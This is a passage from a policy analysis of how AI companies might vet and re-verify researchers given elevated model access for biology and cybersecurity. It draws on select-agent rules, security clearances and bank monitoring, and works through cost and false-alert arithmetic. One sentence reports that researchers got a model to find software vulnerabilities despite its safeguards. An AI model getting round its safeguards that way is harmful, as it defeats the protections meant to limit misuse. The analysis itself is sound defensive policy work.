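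Soldiers and defence contractors may be a poor guide to how scientists would respond to continuous evaluation. The Federal Select Agent Program is a closer precedent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program, which regulates US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Many of the people it covers are civilian researchers at universities and companies, the sort of people who might want elevated access to an AI model.

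Before scientists can work with a listed agent, the FBI must complete a security risk assessment. The FBI takes their fingerprints and searches its databases for disqualifiers set by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution or involvement with terrorism. This test is much narrower than the one for a clearance, since investigators don't assess the scientist's character or interview their friends.

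Approval lasts at most three years, down from five before the government tightened the rules in 2012. It can end sooner, and a laboratory that terminates a scientist's access must immediately tell the government and explain why. Under this rule, the government would have heard about the postdoc's departure in March if the laboratory complied.

The rules are stricter for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, which include the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The institution must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. It must also train staff to report their own problems and any concerns about colleagues, and have procedures for doing so. The government sets these requirements and inspects laboratories, but each institution works out the details. The FBI checks records and the institution monitors the person, so each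 does the work it is better placed to do.

The program's strongest argument for watching approved scientists is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the spores came from. A panel of behavioural experts reviewed his psychiatric records and reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if officials had known about it. If the FBI was right, a credential check couldn't have identified Ivins as a threat, because he was a respected specialist with a good reason to handle the material. But much of the information about his history existed before he was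 hired, so a better first check might have been enough.

Scientific advisers still had doubts about vetting researchers more intensively. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, opposed a formal national programme to assess scientists' reliability. It saw little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become a threat, and feared they would drive people out of the field. That year, a National Research Council committee wanted to keep the FBI check but broaden the appeals process, so that scientists could explain the circumstances of a disqualifying record as well as correct factual errors. The government then required suitability assessments for access to Tier 1 agents but left institutions to run them.

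The rules as a whole seem to have made research more expensive. In a 2010 study of anthrax and Ebola research, Dias and colleagues estimated that each published paper cost two to five times as much in research funding after new US laws tightened control of these agents. Personnel checks are only part of those laws, which also require physical security and record-keeping. Funding also rose quickly over the same period, which might have lowered the number of papers per dollar even without the laws. The estimate is therefore a reason for caution about regulation in general, but it doesn't show what continuous evaluation alone would cost.

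As with clearances, it is hard to say whether the personnel rules prevent attacks. Attacks by scientists were extremely rare before the rules, so a decade without one afterwards proves little. But the program shows that laboratories can keep assessing their scientists and still do research. Those laboratories have locked rooms, inventories and an official whose job is to ensure compliance, whereas a computational biologist who wants elevated AI access may work from a laptop at home.

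### What a government can do that a company can't

An AI company that copied continuous vetting would lack most of what the government uses to run it.

| What vetting requires | The US government | An AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | FBI and many state records, with fingerprints kept on file | Public court records, commercial databases and what the person discloses |
| A hold over the person | Employment, or a contract that depends on the clearance | Terms of use, often agreed with the institution instead of the person |
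| People nearby who can report | Security officers at agencies and contractors | The customer's administrators, or nobody for an independent researcher |
| Standards for decisions | 13 published guidelines, with mitigating factors | The company's own criteria, published only in part |
| Appeals | Formal procedures for challenging a decision | Usually a request that the company look again |
| Records of use | Monitoring of classified networks | Prompts and answers, for as long as it stores them |

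For an AI company, the lack of security staff to follow up alerts may be a bigger problem than the lack of access to criminal records, which is the most obvious gap. In 2013 the Department of Defense had more than 700 staff at its central adjudication office. They supported about 43,500 security managers and officers in military units and contractors' offices, roughly one manager or officer for every hundred people eligible for access. These officers can follow up an alert by talking to the person and the supervisor. An AI company would have to ask a university to do this, and many universities have nobody with that job outside their high-security laboratories.

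Written standards and appeals matter because most adverse records are ambiguous. In fiscal 2013 the department made about 850,000 clearance decisions and denied or revoked only 1.2% of the clearances. Without something like the national guidelines, two reviewers at an AI company might treat the same arrest differently, and the researcher could not show that one of them was wrong.

Even the government struggles to resolve alerts promptly. ExecutiveGov reports complaints that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' employees from moving to new positions. The DCSA has also had trouble contacting some of the people whose records triggered the alerts. A small team at an AI company could similarly, and easily, leave a researcher with a suspended account and no idea when anyone would review it.

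The company does have some advantages. It can restrict an account within seconds and restore it just as fast. Losing access to a model is also usually less serious than losing a clearance, which can put someone out of a job, so a company could reasonably suspend access on weaker evidence. But losing access becomes more serious as researchers come to depend on the models. A laboratory halfway through a project might lose months of work to a false alarm.

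### Possible substitutes

The cheapest substitute is institutional attestation, in which a university regularly confirms that its researchers still work there, still need access and have given no cause for concern. The university can easily confirm the first two points from its own records. The third is less reliable, because the people who know about a problem may not tell whoever signs the form. Teixeira's higher commanders could have signed such a form in good faith, since his squadron doesn't appear to have told them the full story.

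An AI company could strengthen attestation by borrowing from the Select Agent Program, which requires institutions to have a reporting procedure and sends inspectors to check compliance. The company could ask to see a university's procedure and interview the person responsible for it. If the university refused, the company could only end its access.

Commercial background checks would give a company some independent information. Herbig and colleagues report that in the 2012 contractor test, investigations using commercial data providers instead of ACES found issues at rates of 75.2% and 69.4%, compared with 78.7% for a traditional investigation. The small gap suggests that commercial data could reveal much of what government databases do. But those results presumably also relied on interviews and questionnaires, which a company might not have. The records are also mostly American, so they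 would contain little about a scientist who had just arrived from abroad.

More importantly, it is unclear whether the company should want these records. Clearance investigators look for debts partly because foreign intelligence services pay for secrets. A researcher in debt has no such obvious buyer for answers about virology, although a criminal might pay to use the researcher's account. Convictions for violence or fraud seem more relevant, but the company could get most of the benefit of continuous checks by checking once and asking the researcher to report new convictions.

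A federal vetting body could do the most thorough job. It would check the records, hear appeals and tell the company only whether the person was approved, so the company would never see an arrest record or a psychiatric history. Researchers could use one approval with several companies. There is precedent for government involvement, since Anthropic and the US government already review applications together for the highest tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme.

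This would probably require a new law. The FBI's authority to assess select agent scientists comes from statutes about handling dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it doesn't obviously extend to people who only ask a model about them. In the meantime, a company could ask researchers for proof of any select agent approval they already hold, which would show that the FBI had found no legal disqualifier within the past three years. Requiring this approval would exclude most biologists, including nearly everyone who works outside the United States.

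## How often trust should be re-verified

A select agent approval could be almost three years old when a researcher shows it to an AI company, and much can change in that time. A company that wants fresher information has to decide how often to check again. Simple arithmetic helps with this decision and shows that the quality of a check often matters more than its frequency.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

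Suppose a company checks each researcher every T years, and the checks always catch relevant changes, such as a researcher leaving the laboratory. If a change is equally likely to happen at any time between two checks, the company will detect it an average of T/2 years after it happens.

Most checks miss some changes. Let d be the probability that a single check catches the change, and assume for now that this probability stays the same however many earlier checks have missed it. It then takes 1/d checks on average to catch the change, so four checks if d is one in four. The first check comes after T/2 on average, and each of the others adds a further T:

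average delay = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

| Interval (T) | Chance that one check catches the change (d) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Certain | 5 years |
| 6 months | Certain | 3 months |
| 6 months | One in four | 1 year 9 months |

Frequent checks can therefore still be slow to catch changes if they are weak. A company that checked every six months and caught a quarter of changes each time would take as long, on average, to catch a change as one that did a perfect check every three and a half years. Some changes would take much longer than average to catch. After two years and four checks, the company would still have missed about 32% of the changes.

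Improving the check helps more than repeating it more often. If the company with weak checks doubled its chance of catching a change from one in four to one in two, the average delay would fall from 21 months to 9. Halving the interval to three months instead would reduce the delay only to 10.5 months.

The probability d that a check catches a change depends on the kind of change. A yearly check might catch a postdoc's departure 95% of the time but a private grievance only 2% of the time. The average delay before detection would then be between six and seven months for the departure and about 50 years for the grievance. Checking twice a year would catch the departure about three months sooner, but it would still take about 25 years to catch the grievance.

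### The cheapest interval

Checking researchers more often costs more but reduces the harm from misuse. To find the interval with the lowest total cost, suppose that checks are perfect and cost c each. Every year, a fraction r of the approved researchers start to misuse their access, and each does harm worth h per year until detected.

If each check costs c and checks are T years apart, checking one researcher costs c/T a year. Suppose the researcher has a probability r of becoming untrustworthy each year, and would then do harm h per year until detected. The expected harm is rhT/2 a year, because detection takes T/2 years on average. The sum of the two is lowest when they are equal, which happens when T = √(2c/(hr)).

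Suppose a check costs $200, one researcher in 10,000 becomes untrustworthy each year, and each year that this goes undetected causes $10 million in harm. All three numbers are invented. The cheapest interval between checks would then be about 7.6 months.

| Interval | Checks, per researcher per year | Expected harm, per researcher per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $800 | $125 | $925 |
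| 6 months | $400 | $250 | $650 |
| 7.6 months | $316 | $316 | $632 |
| 1 year | $200 | $500 | $700 |
| 5 years | $40 | $2,500 | $2,540 |
| 10 years | $20 | $5,000 | $5,020 |

On these numbers it hardly matters whether the company checks every six months or every year, but ten years would be a bad mistake.

The harm is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. At $100 million a year, the cheapest interval would fall to 2.4 months, and at $1 million it would rise to two years. Nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of a hundred, so a company can't use the formula to justify choosing six months over a year. Under the formula, though, intervals of five or ten years look hard to defend unless the harm is very small or the checks are very expensive.

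The interval a company chooses also depends on whose harm it counts. If a company expected to bear only a tenth of the damage from a misused account, it would find re-verifying every two years cheapest, even though every 7.6 months would be best for everyone. This is an argument for having a regulator set a maximum interval.

The cheapest interval depends on h and r only through their product, so a common minor problem can justify the same interval as a rare serious one. If one researcher in five left their job each year, and each account left open did an expected $5,000 of harm a year, the cheapest interval for a $200 check would again be 7.6 months. But a company can detect departures for much less. If looking someone up in a staff directory cost $2, the cheapest interval would be about 23 days.

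Weak checks need to be repeated more often. If a $200 check caught only a quarter of the researchers who turned, the cheapest interval would be just under three months, and the total cost would rise from $632 to $1,673 per researcher per year. A perfect check costing $1,400, repeated every 20 months, would cost the same overall. A company should therefore be willing to pay up to seven times as much for a check that never misses, although no such check exists for intent. The most sensible schedule probably combines an automated employment check every month or so with a more thorough review every year or two.

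### Where the model fails

In the model, harm builds up steadily, but someone might do all the damage within days. If a researcher turned malicious and got everything they wanted from the AI in two weeks, a half-yearly check would have about a one-in-13 chance of falling within that period. No affordable schedule of credential checks is frequent enough for this, so the company would have to rely on real-time blocking and on monitoring use. Biology is a partial exception because making anything from the answers could take months in a laboratory, so a later check might still prompt someone to look into that work.

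A person who knows the date of the next check can also plan around it by acting just after one check and finishing before the next. A company could prevent this by checking each researcher once a year on a random date. Checks would then catch changes that nobody had timed after an average of seven months instead of six, which seems a small drawback.

Another problem is that the harm may be a single catastrophe. An expected harm of $10 million a year could come from someone who steadily does that much damage, or from someone with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a trillion dollars' worth. The formula gives the same interval for both. But nobody can tell a one-in-100,000 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance, and the higher chance would cut the cheapest interval to 2.4 months. Many people would also pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster that society might not recover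 from.

The least realistic assumption is that each check is an independent chance to catch the person. A check that catches a quarter of changes might catch the same sort of person every time and always miss the rest. In that case the company would have missed 75% of the changes after two years, instead of 32%, and further checks would never reduce this. Credential checks have this weakness, since a malicious virologist's doctorate is as genuine at the tenth check as at the first. Automated record checks have it too, and could have run every day without finding what Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw.

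Varying the checks should help, because someone who passes one might not pass another. A company could examine documents at first, call the head of the laboratory the next year, and compare how the account has been used with the approved project the year after.

### The intervals in use

Companies and governments re-verify trust at intervals from six months to ten years. US banks and OpenAI's biology programmes set no fixed date and depend mainly on someone noticing a change.

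| Approval | Interval | Average delay if every check works | Average delay if one check in four works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one high-risk biology project (reportedly) | 6 months | 3 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Anthropic, a team's standard biology use (reportedly) | 1 year | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| US approval to handle select agents | Up to 3 years | 1 year 6 months | 10 years 6 months |
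| Top Secret clearance, before continuous vetting | 5 years | 2 years 6 months | 17 years 6 months |
| Secret clearance, before continuous vetting | 10 years | 5 years | 35 years |

The delays in the last column are so long that many people would retire or move on before a check caught them. Checks can be fairly weak only if they are repeated at one of the two shortest intervals.

The cost formula can also be solved for the amount of harm that would make a given interval the cheapest. In 2014, a Secret investigation of a service member or contractor cost $210. If one holder in 10,000 became disloyal each year, ten years would be the cheapest interval only if an undetected disloyal holder did about $42,000 of harm a year. The same calculation for Top Secret, with a $3,959 investigation every five years, gives about $3.2 million. Top Secret leaks are presumably worse, but it is hard to believe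 they are 75 times worse, so officials probably set these intervals by habit and budget.

A short interval is useful only if the company can keep to it. A review that takes a month adds a third to the average delay under perfect six-monthly checks, but almost nothing under checks every ten years. Six-monthly checks also need twice the staff of yearly ones, and the government's experience with Top Secret reinvestigations shows how easily a backlog can lengthen an interval.

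### Ending access with the project

In June 2025, researchers studying how to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers suggested an alternative to regular revalidation. A developer might grant defenders access only until they finish a specific task, such as finding and patching the zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) in one software component.

A major advantage of project-based expiry is that the company doesn't have to find a reason to remove a researcher's access, as it does under most other arrangements. Access ends unless the researcher can give a reason to continue it. This also limits unused access, so a security researcher who has patched the component has no open account for a thief to steal the following year.

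This works less well in biology because it is harder to say when a project is finished. Anyone can test whether a patch works, but a vaccine programme may run for a decade and change direction several times. Researchers would also have reason to describe their projects broadly and avoid declaring them complete. And scientists often need to return to finished work, for instance when a journal reviewer asks for another analysis six months later.

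A company could re-verify trust on the end date of the grant or the approved protocol, which somebody outside the laboratory has set. But a five-year grant would leave five years between checks. It would be safer to end access when the project ends or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Anthropic's reported rule for high-risk biology projects is close to this.

Even then, the postdoc's project might continue for years after the postdoc left in March, so the approval would have to name the people as well as the work.

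### When the model changes

When a company replaces a model with a more capable one, a person approved for the old model may be just as trustworthy as before, but misuse of the access could do more harm. By the cost formula, a model that made misuse four times as harmful would halve the lowest-cost interval between checks. Carter and Butchello's framework, which requires stricter checks for riskier biological tools, also supports re-verifying users after some upgrades. If an upgrade moved a tool up a risk level, its existing users would have passed a check designed for a safer tool.

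The main argument against re-checking is that models change often. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* dates the next version to 1 September, twelve weeks later. At that pace, a laboratory would have to requalify about four times a year if every version required it. Most of these checks would reveal nothing new about the laboratory, and any that ran late would interrupt its work or leave it on an older model. Anthropic can also address a new danger by changing the model's safeguards, which requires nothing from the researchers.

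OpenAI partly lets approval carry over to new models. In *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it promises that eligible organisations will keep getting the latest Rosalind models as it releases them, but customers need a further review to move up to the Research tier. This is a reasonable compromise if OpenAI moves its most dangerous new abilities into the higher tier. If it let the lower tier's models grow steadily more capable, a customer could gain abilities that nobody had considered when approving that customer.

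A company could guard against this by deciding in advance which abilities would trigger a re-check, such as correctly helping with a step that earlier models got wrong. The re-check could be short. A new model doesn't change anyone's identity or qualifications, so the company would mainly need to ask whether the approved project needs the new ability. If it doesn't, the laboratory could stay on the old model or use the new one with that ability blocked.

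Some model upgrades reduce the need for elevated access. Anthropic now lets the general public use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. A security team that had sought elevated access only to find vulnerabilities could give it up, leaving Anthropic with one fewer privileged account to monitor. A re-check after an upgrade is a good time to ask whether users still need elevated access, because they are unlikely to offer to give it up.

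### When the rules change

The rules about who may use a model can also change even when the person and the model stay the same. This happened to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders.

On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

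Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government was concerned about the models' safeguards, not any particular user. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, though Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

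Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Anthropic's invitation-only cybersecurity programme, but Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of nearly three weeks.

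No re-verification interval would have prevented this. With six-monthly checks, Anthropic would have needed up to six months to ask every user about their nationality, and it had to comply at once. The episode is better evidence for recording facts such as nationality at the first check. If Anthropic had known each Mythos 5 user's nationality, it could have kept the model running for Americans. This would have been much harder for Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to hundreds of millions of people.

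Approving institutions instead of individuals makes the problem worse, since the company may not know who works there and many virology laboratories employ people from several countries. Anthropic's policy on consumer identity checks, which can involve a government ID, doesn't apply to its Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Organisations usually get elevated access through these kinds of accounts. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

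Similar interventions may follow. Wingrove and Metz reported that on the day the Commerce Department partly relented, OpenAI said it would, at the administration's request, limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the US government. But the next order could depend on where a researcher lives, who funds the laboratory or which pathogens it keeps, and a company can't record every fact that might matter.

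It would be more practical for a company to prepare to ask its customers a new question quickly. The company could require each customer to keep a current list of its users and to answer urgent questions about them within two days. OpenAI's biology terms come close to this but set no deadline for answering its requests for documents. Two days would still have been too slow for the order of 12 June, so Anthropic would have had to cut everyone off that evening. But if the government had accepted the customers' answers, Anthropic could have started restoring access for American users of Mythos 5 early the following week.

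## Which signals should trigger review, and how many would be wrong

An AI company can review a researcher again at a scheduled check, after a new government order, or in response to a signal, meaning a fact or event that casts doubt on the original approval. Honest researchers produce these signals too, and because nearly all researchers are honest, most alerts will involve someone who has done nothing wrong.

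### Four kinds of signal

A signal can concern a researcher's status, account, use of the model or personal life.

| Signal | Who could see it | How it bears on misuse | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status: a job ends or a project closes | The university's personnel or grants office | The reason for the access has gone, and perhaps the supervisor too | A similar post elsewhere, a project renewed under another name, out-of-date records |
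| Account: a sign-in from a new place, or signs of shared credentials | The AI company, and the university if it runs the login | Somebody else may be using the approval | A conference, a new laptop, a change in the university's network |
| Use: requests outside the declared purpose, or repeated flagged outputs | The AI company | This is the closest evidence to the harm itself | A new grant, a favour for a colleague, ordinary work on a dangerous pathogen |
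| Personal: an arrest, financial distress or a report by a colleague | Courts, credit agencies, employers, colleagues | It may suggest a motive or poor judgement | A dropped charge, a divorce, a medical bill, a colleague with a grudge |

A signal is strong if malicious users produce it much more often than honest ones, so signals within one group can differ a lot in strength. Marshall and colleagues would let models discuss general methods of virus engineering with verified researchers, but would have them refuse nearly everyone detailed guidance on evading DNA order screening. Many virologists have reason to ask about the first topic and very few about the second, so a request for help evading screening is much stronger evidence of malice. Even that request can be innocent, since some biosecurity researchers test screening systems for a living. Marshall and colleagues designed their categories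 of requests to judge single prompts, and haven't tested whether they help find malicious users.

### One malicious user in 10,000

Suppose a company has approved 10,000 people and one of them is malicious. It has a signal that catches 80% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The signal will flag about 100 of the 9,999 honest users, and it has an 80% chance of flagging the malicious one. The share of flagged users who are malicious is therefore:

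0.8 / (0.8 + 100) = 0.8%

If the company cut the false-alert rate to 0.1%, the signal would flag only about ten honest users, and the share of flagged users who are malicious would rise to about 7%. Improving the catch rate would help much less. A signal that caught every malicious user but still flagged 1% of honest ones would raise that share only to 1%.

A signal can be useful even if 99% of the accounts it flags belong to honest people. The company has to examine about 101 accounts instead of 10,000, which at two hours each takes roughly 200 hours instead of 20,000. Whether the signal is worth having depends mostly on how the company treats the 100 honest people. Asking each of them a short question seems reasonable, but suspending them all would interrupt 100 laboratories to stop at most one person.

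False alerts also accumulate. If the signal wrongly flagged a random 1% of honest users every month, about 45% of them would have had at least one false alert after five years. A company that permanently marked everyone it flagged would by then have marked almost half its honest customers.

Status signals avoid most of this problem because the changes they detect are common. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 researchers leave their jobs in a year, and a link to personnel records catches 95% of the departures and wrongly flags 1% of the people who stayed, the same false-alert rate as before. The company would get 1,900 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 96% would be correct. A company can therefore end access as soon as it learns of a departure, and restore it for the few people whose records were wrong.

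### What combining signals gains

Two signals together can be much better evidence than either alone. Before any alert, the odds that a user is malicious are 1 to 9,999. Each signal multiplies the odds by its catch rate divided by its false-alert rate, which here is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. After one signal, the odds are 80 to 9,999. After two, they are 6,400 to 9,999, or a 39% probability.

This multiplication works only if the signals are independent, meaning that an honest user who sets off one is no more likely than anyone else to set off the other. Real signals often share a cause. A virologist who starts a new collaboration may, in the same week, ask about unfamiliar viruses, get more flagged outputs and sign in from the partner's laboratory.

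| What triggers a review | Chance of catching the malicious user | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal with 1% false alerts | 80% | 100 | 0.8% |
| One signal with 0.1% false alerts | 80% | 10 | 7% |
| Either of two independent signals, 1% each | 96% | 199 | 0.5% |
| Both of two independent signals, 1% each | 64% | 1 | 39% |
| Both signals, if half the honest users who set off one also set off the other | 64% | 50 | 1.3% |

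In the last row, the company's second piece of evidence adds very little to the first. The running total that Feldman and colleagues propose would count the virologist's new grant three times if it simply added up signals. They accept that hosts will have to tune their thresholds on real data.

The most useful second signal is one that rules out the usual innocent explanation for the first. If a laboratory's questions have moved outside its declared purpose, the innocent explanation is that it has started a new project. The company would learn little from more flagged outputs on the new subject, but much more if the head of the laboratory said there was no new project.

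Requiring both signals also misses more malicious users, 36% instead of 20% in the example. A company could reasonably ask the user a question after one signal and restrict access only after two.

### What clearance alerts turn out to be

The 1% in the example is invented, but the US clearance system produces alerts at a similar rate. Jones cites an official figure for late 2025 of about 1.13 new alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled in continuous vetting. At that rate, a company with 10,000 approved users would get about 113 alerts a quarter.

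Validation removes many alerts about the wrong person, but an accurate alert can still have nothing to do with misuse.

Slides from DCSA (2021) list 44,000 valid alerts, mostly about crime and money, and label 19,000 of them (43%) "actionable". The Performance Accountability Council uses that word to mean that neither the person nor anyone else had already reported the issue, not that the issue was serious. More than half of the valid alerts therefore seem to have covered issues officials already knew about.

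Most alerts are also minor. The Department of Homeland Security rated 92% of its alerts low risk, 6% medium and 2% high, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*.

It is harder to tell how many alerts led to someone losing their clearance, because DCSA's slides combine revocations that began with automated checks and those that began with incident reports. The Army's pilot of automated checks gives a better idea. About one in seven of the people it flagged had their clearances revoked or suspended.

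One in seven is far better than the 0.8% in the example, but the Army was looking for people whose records made them unsuitable for a clearance, and they are much more common than malicious people. DCSA's chart of reasons for denying or revoking contractors' clearances has five categories, none of which is mishandling secrets: crime, finances, personal conduct, drugs and alcohol. An AI company that copied these checks would mostly find researchers with debts or drunk-driving charges.

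The number of alerts also depends heavily on how the system works. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in mid-2025. Jones estimates from an official chart that new alerts then peaked near 125,000 and fell to about 50,000 the next quarter. The government probably changed whom it checked, which databases it searched or how it counted, because cleared people's behavior can't have worsened and then improved that much so quickly. The council gives no explanation.

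All these figures should be read with some caution. GAO checked agencies' statistics for 2024 and found that 86% of the continuous vetting figures were inaccurate or incomplete. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors are still asking DCSA what types of alerts it gets and how long they take to resolve.

### What bank alerts turn out to be

Banks have used automated monitoring for much longer than AI companies. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, puts the average false-positive rate of their systems at roughly 90% to 95%, meaning the share of alerts that are false, not the share of honest customers flagged. So about 5% to 10% of alerts are right, similar to the example with 0.1% false alerts. But a bank generally counts an alert as right if the activity looks suspicious enough to report, and many reported customers have presumably committed no crime.

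It is unclear how useful suspicious activity reports are to the police. ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of criminal investigations by the US tax authority had a main subject linked to such a report. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the rules, points out that only 11.7% of these investigations began with one. Both figures can be right, because the reports may be more useful for investigating existing suspects than for finding new ones. The same may be true of an AI company's alerts, since a weak alert from last month could become important when a university calls about a researcher.

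Neither figure shows what share of the reports are useful. Banks and other businesses filed more than 28.7 million reports in fiscal 2025, most of them about large cash transactions. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so the Treasury can't tell banks which ones helped. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, says it wants the authorities to judge banks partly on whether they provide "highly useful information".

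An AI company could avoid the Treasury's problem by recording the outcome of every review. It would soon learn which signals mostly flag people who are changing projects, but learning which ones flag malicious users would take much longer. With one malicious user in 10,000, the company might wait years for a single confirmed case.

### Whether personal trouble predicts harm

The argument for using personal signals rests mostly on past cases of notorious insiders, such as the Navy Yard gunman and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters. A company needs to know how many people in trouble go on to misuse their access, and it can't learn that from cases chosen because they ended badly.

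The Army pilot puts an upper limit on how well debt could identify malicious users. It found 24 people with more than $25,000 in unpaid debt, equivalent to about 70 in 10,000. Even if the one malicious user in those 10,000 were certain to be among the 70, more than 98% of the people with such debts would be innocent. The true figure is probably higher, since many malicious people have no such debts.

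Debt or an arrest may still raise the odds of misuse several times over, which would matter if the company already had worrying evidence from someone's use of the model. Either is much too weak to act on alone. The US biosecurity advisers who opposed a national reliability programme in 2009 had similar doubts.

*Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, an article on a job site for people with clearances, argues that many lapses stem from ordinary stress and that a person's response matters more than the lapse. It recommends offering early help, such as an assistance programme. That is sensible for an employer, but an AI company has no such help to offer, so a researcher who told it about a debt would gain nothing and could lose access.

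Personal and account signals can also unfairly flag foreign-born researchers, who are more likely to sign in from abroad while visiting family, to send money overseas, and to have names that software confuses when it converts them from another alphabet. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 users were born abroad, and a sign-in signal wrongly flags 3% of them but 0.5% of the others. It would wrongly flag 90 foreign-born researchers and 35 others. Foreign-born researchers would make up 30% of users but 72% of false alerts, without being any more likely to misuse the model.

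This kind of bias can appear to confirm itself, because reviewers who spend more time on foreign-born researchers will find more of their small breaches of the terms, which makes the signal look accurate. A company could reduce the problem by comparing sign-ins with the person's own travel pattern instead of everybody else's. It could also measure false-alert rates for different groups, but would have to collect more personal information to do so.

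A company may also decide that reviewing some customers isn't worth the trouble. An estimated 80% of banks in communities near the US border with Mexico had closed customer accounts over money-laundering concerns, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018). Customers there used more cash, which can indicate money laundering but is also how many ordinary businesses get paid. Some of the closures may have been justified. Still, an AI company might similarly find it cheaper to refuse a laboratory with many foreign researchers than to review the alerts it triggers.

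Mental illness is an even worse signal. Most people with a mental illness never harm anyone, and some researchers would avoid treatment if a diagnosis could end their access. A company should ask about conduct, such as threats or missing materials, and ignore diagnoses and general impressions that someone is unstable. It also has to consider who is reporting. The old supervisor is best placed to report the postdoc's grievance over credit, but may be on the other side of the dispute.

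Feldman and colleagues prefer fixed exclusion criteria to subjective judgements of trustworthiness. They would have hosts refuse anyone who is on US government sanctions, terrorism or trade lists, or who has been convicted under biological weapons laws, and would leave anything more personal to institutions. These criteria would produce few false alerts, apart from mistaken identity, but would catch very few people. A reasonable compromise is to add credible threats and convictions for serious violence or fraud to the events that trigger a review, and to consider other personal trouble only when there is already evidence from the account or its use.

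### From a question to an appeal

Since most alerts are false, an honest researcher should usually be able to deal with the first response in a few minutes. The company could ask what has changed and have the laboratory confirm the answer. It should save the relevant records before asking, because asking also warns a malicious user.

If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the company could pause only the sensitive part of the researcher's access. The researcher would keep the public version of the model and could continue most other work. Someone who understands the science would then review the requests with a contact at the researcher's institution. Clearance holders' employers want a similar role. Jamison reports that LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH urged DCSA to involve companies' security officers in resolving alerts.

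Each step provides another signal, so the evidence improves as the case goes on. Suppose, using invented rates, that the question clears 90% of the honest users but also half of the malicious ones, and that the review clears 90% of the remaining honest users and a quarter of the remaining malicious ones.

| Stage | Honest users still under suspicion | Chance that the malicious user is | Share of suspects who are malicious |
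|---|---|---|---|
| After the signal | 100 | 80% | 0.8% |
| After the question | 10 | 40% | 4% |
| After human review | 1 | 30% | 23% |

The company would now suspend only one honest user instead of 100, but it would catch the malicious user just 30% of the time, and about three-quarters of the people it suspended would still be innocent. A more suspicious reviewer would catch more malicious users but also suspend more honest ones.

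Some signals justify skipping steps. A company that finds a customer's API key on a criminal forum should cancel it immediately, since the customer can get a new one the same day. An unmistakable request for help with a weapon justifies suspending the account before asking the customer about it.

A pause can easily last too long. Slides attached to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from ISOO, the office that oversees the protection of classified information, show that parts of the Department of Homeland Security took from about 15 to 71 days, on average, to decide what to do about an alert. Losing access for 71 days could ruin a short project. A company could make pauses for minor alerts end automatically after a few days unless a reviewer gives a reason to extend them. It shouldn't do this for the most serious alerts, because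 a malicious user could regain access before a busy reviewer got to the case.

Suspended researchers also need a way to appeal. Before the government can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance, an independent legal office reviews its written reasons. According to ISOO's minutes, the office reviewed 1,024 of these statements in a year and rejected 90, almost 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate. Trained staff had prepared those cases under published guidelines, so an AI company with a small team and private criteria would probably make more mistakes.

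OpenAI's terms for biology research don't describe an appeals process, and Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host. A basic process would need a reviewer who took no part in the first decision, a deadline, and a chance for the researcher and the institution to submit evidence. The company would also have to tell the researcher what it was worried about. It could name the requests so that an honest researcher could respond, without revealing how its software found them. This would give a malicious user little help in avoiding detection.

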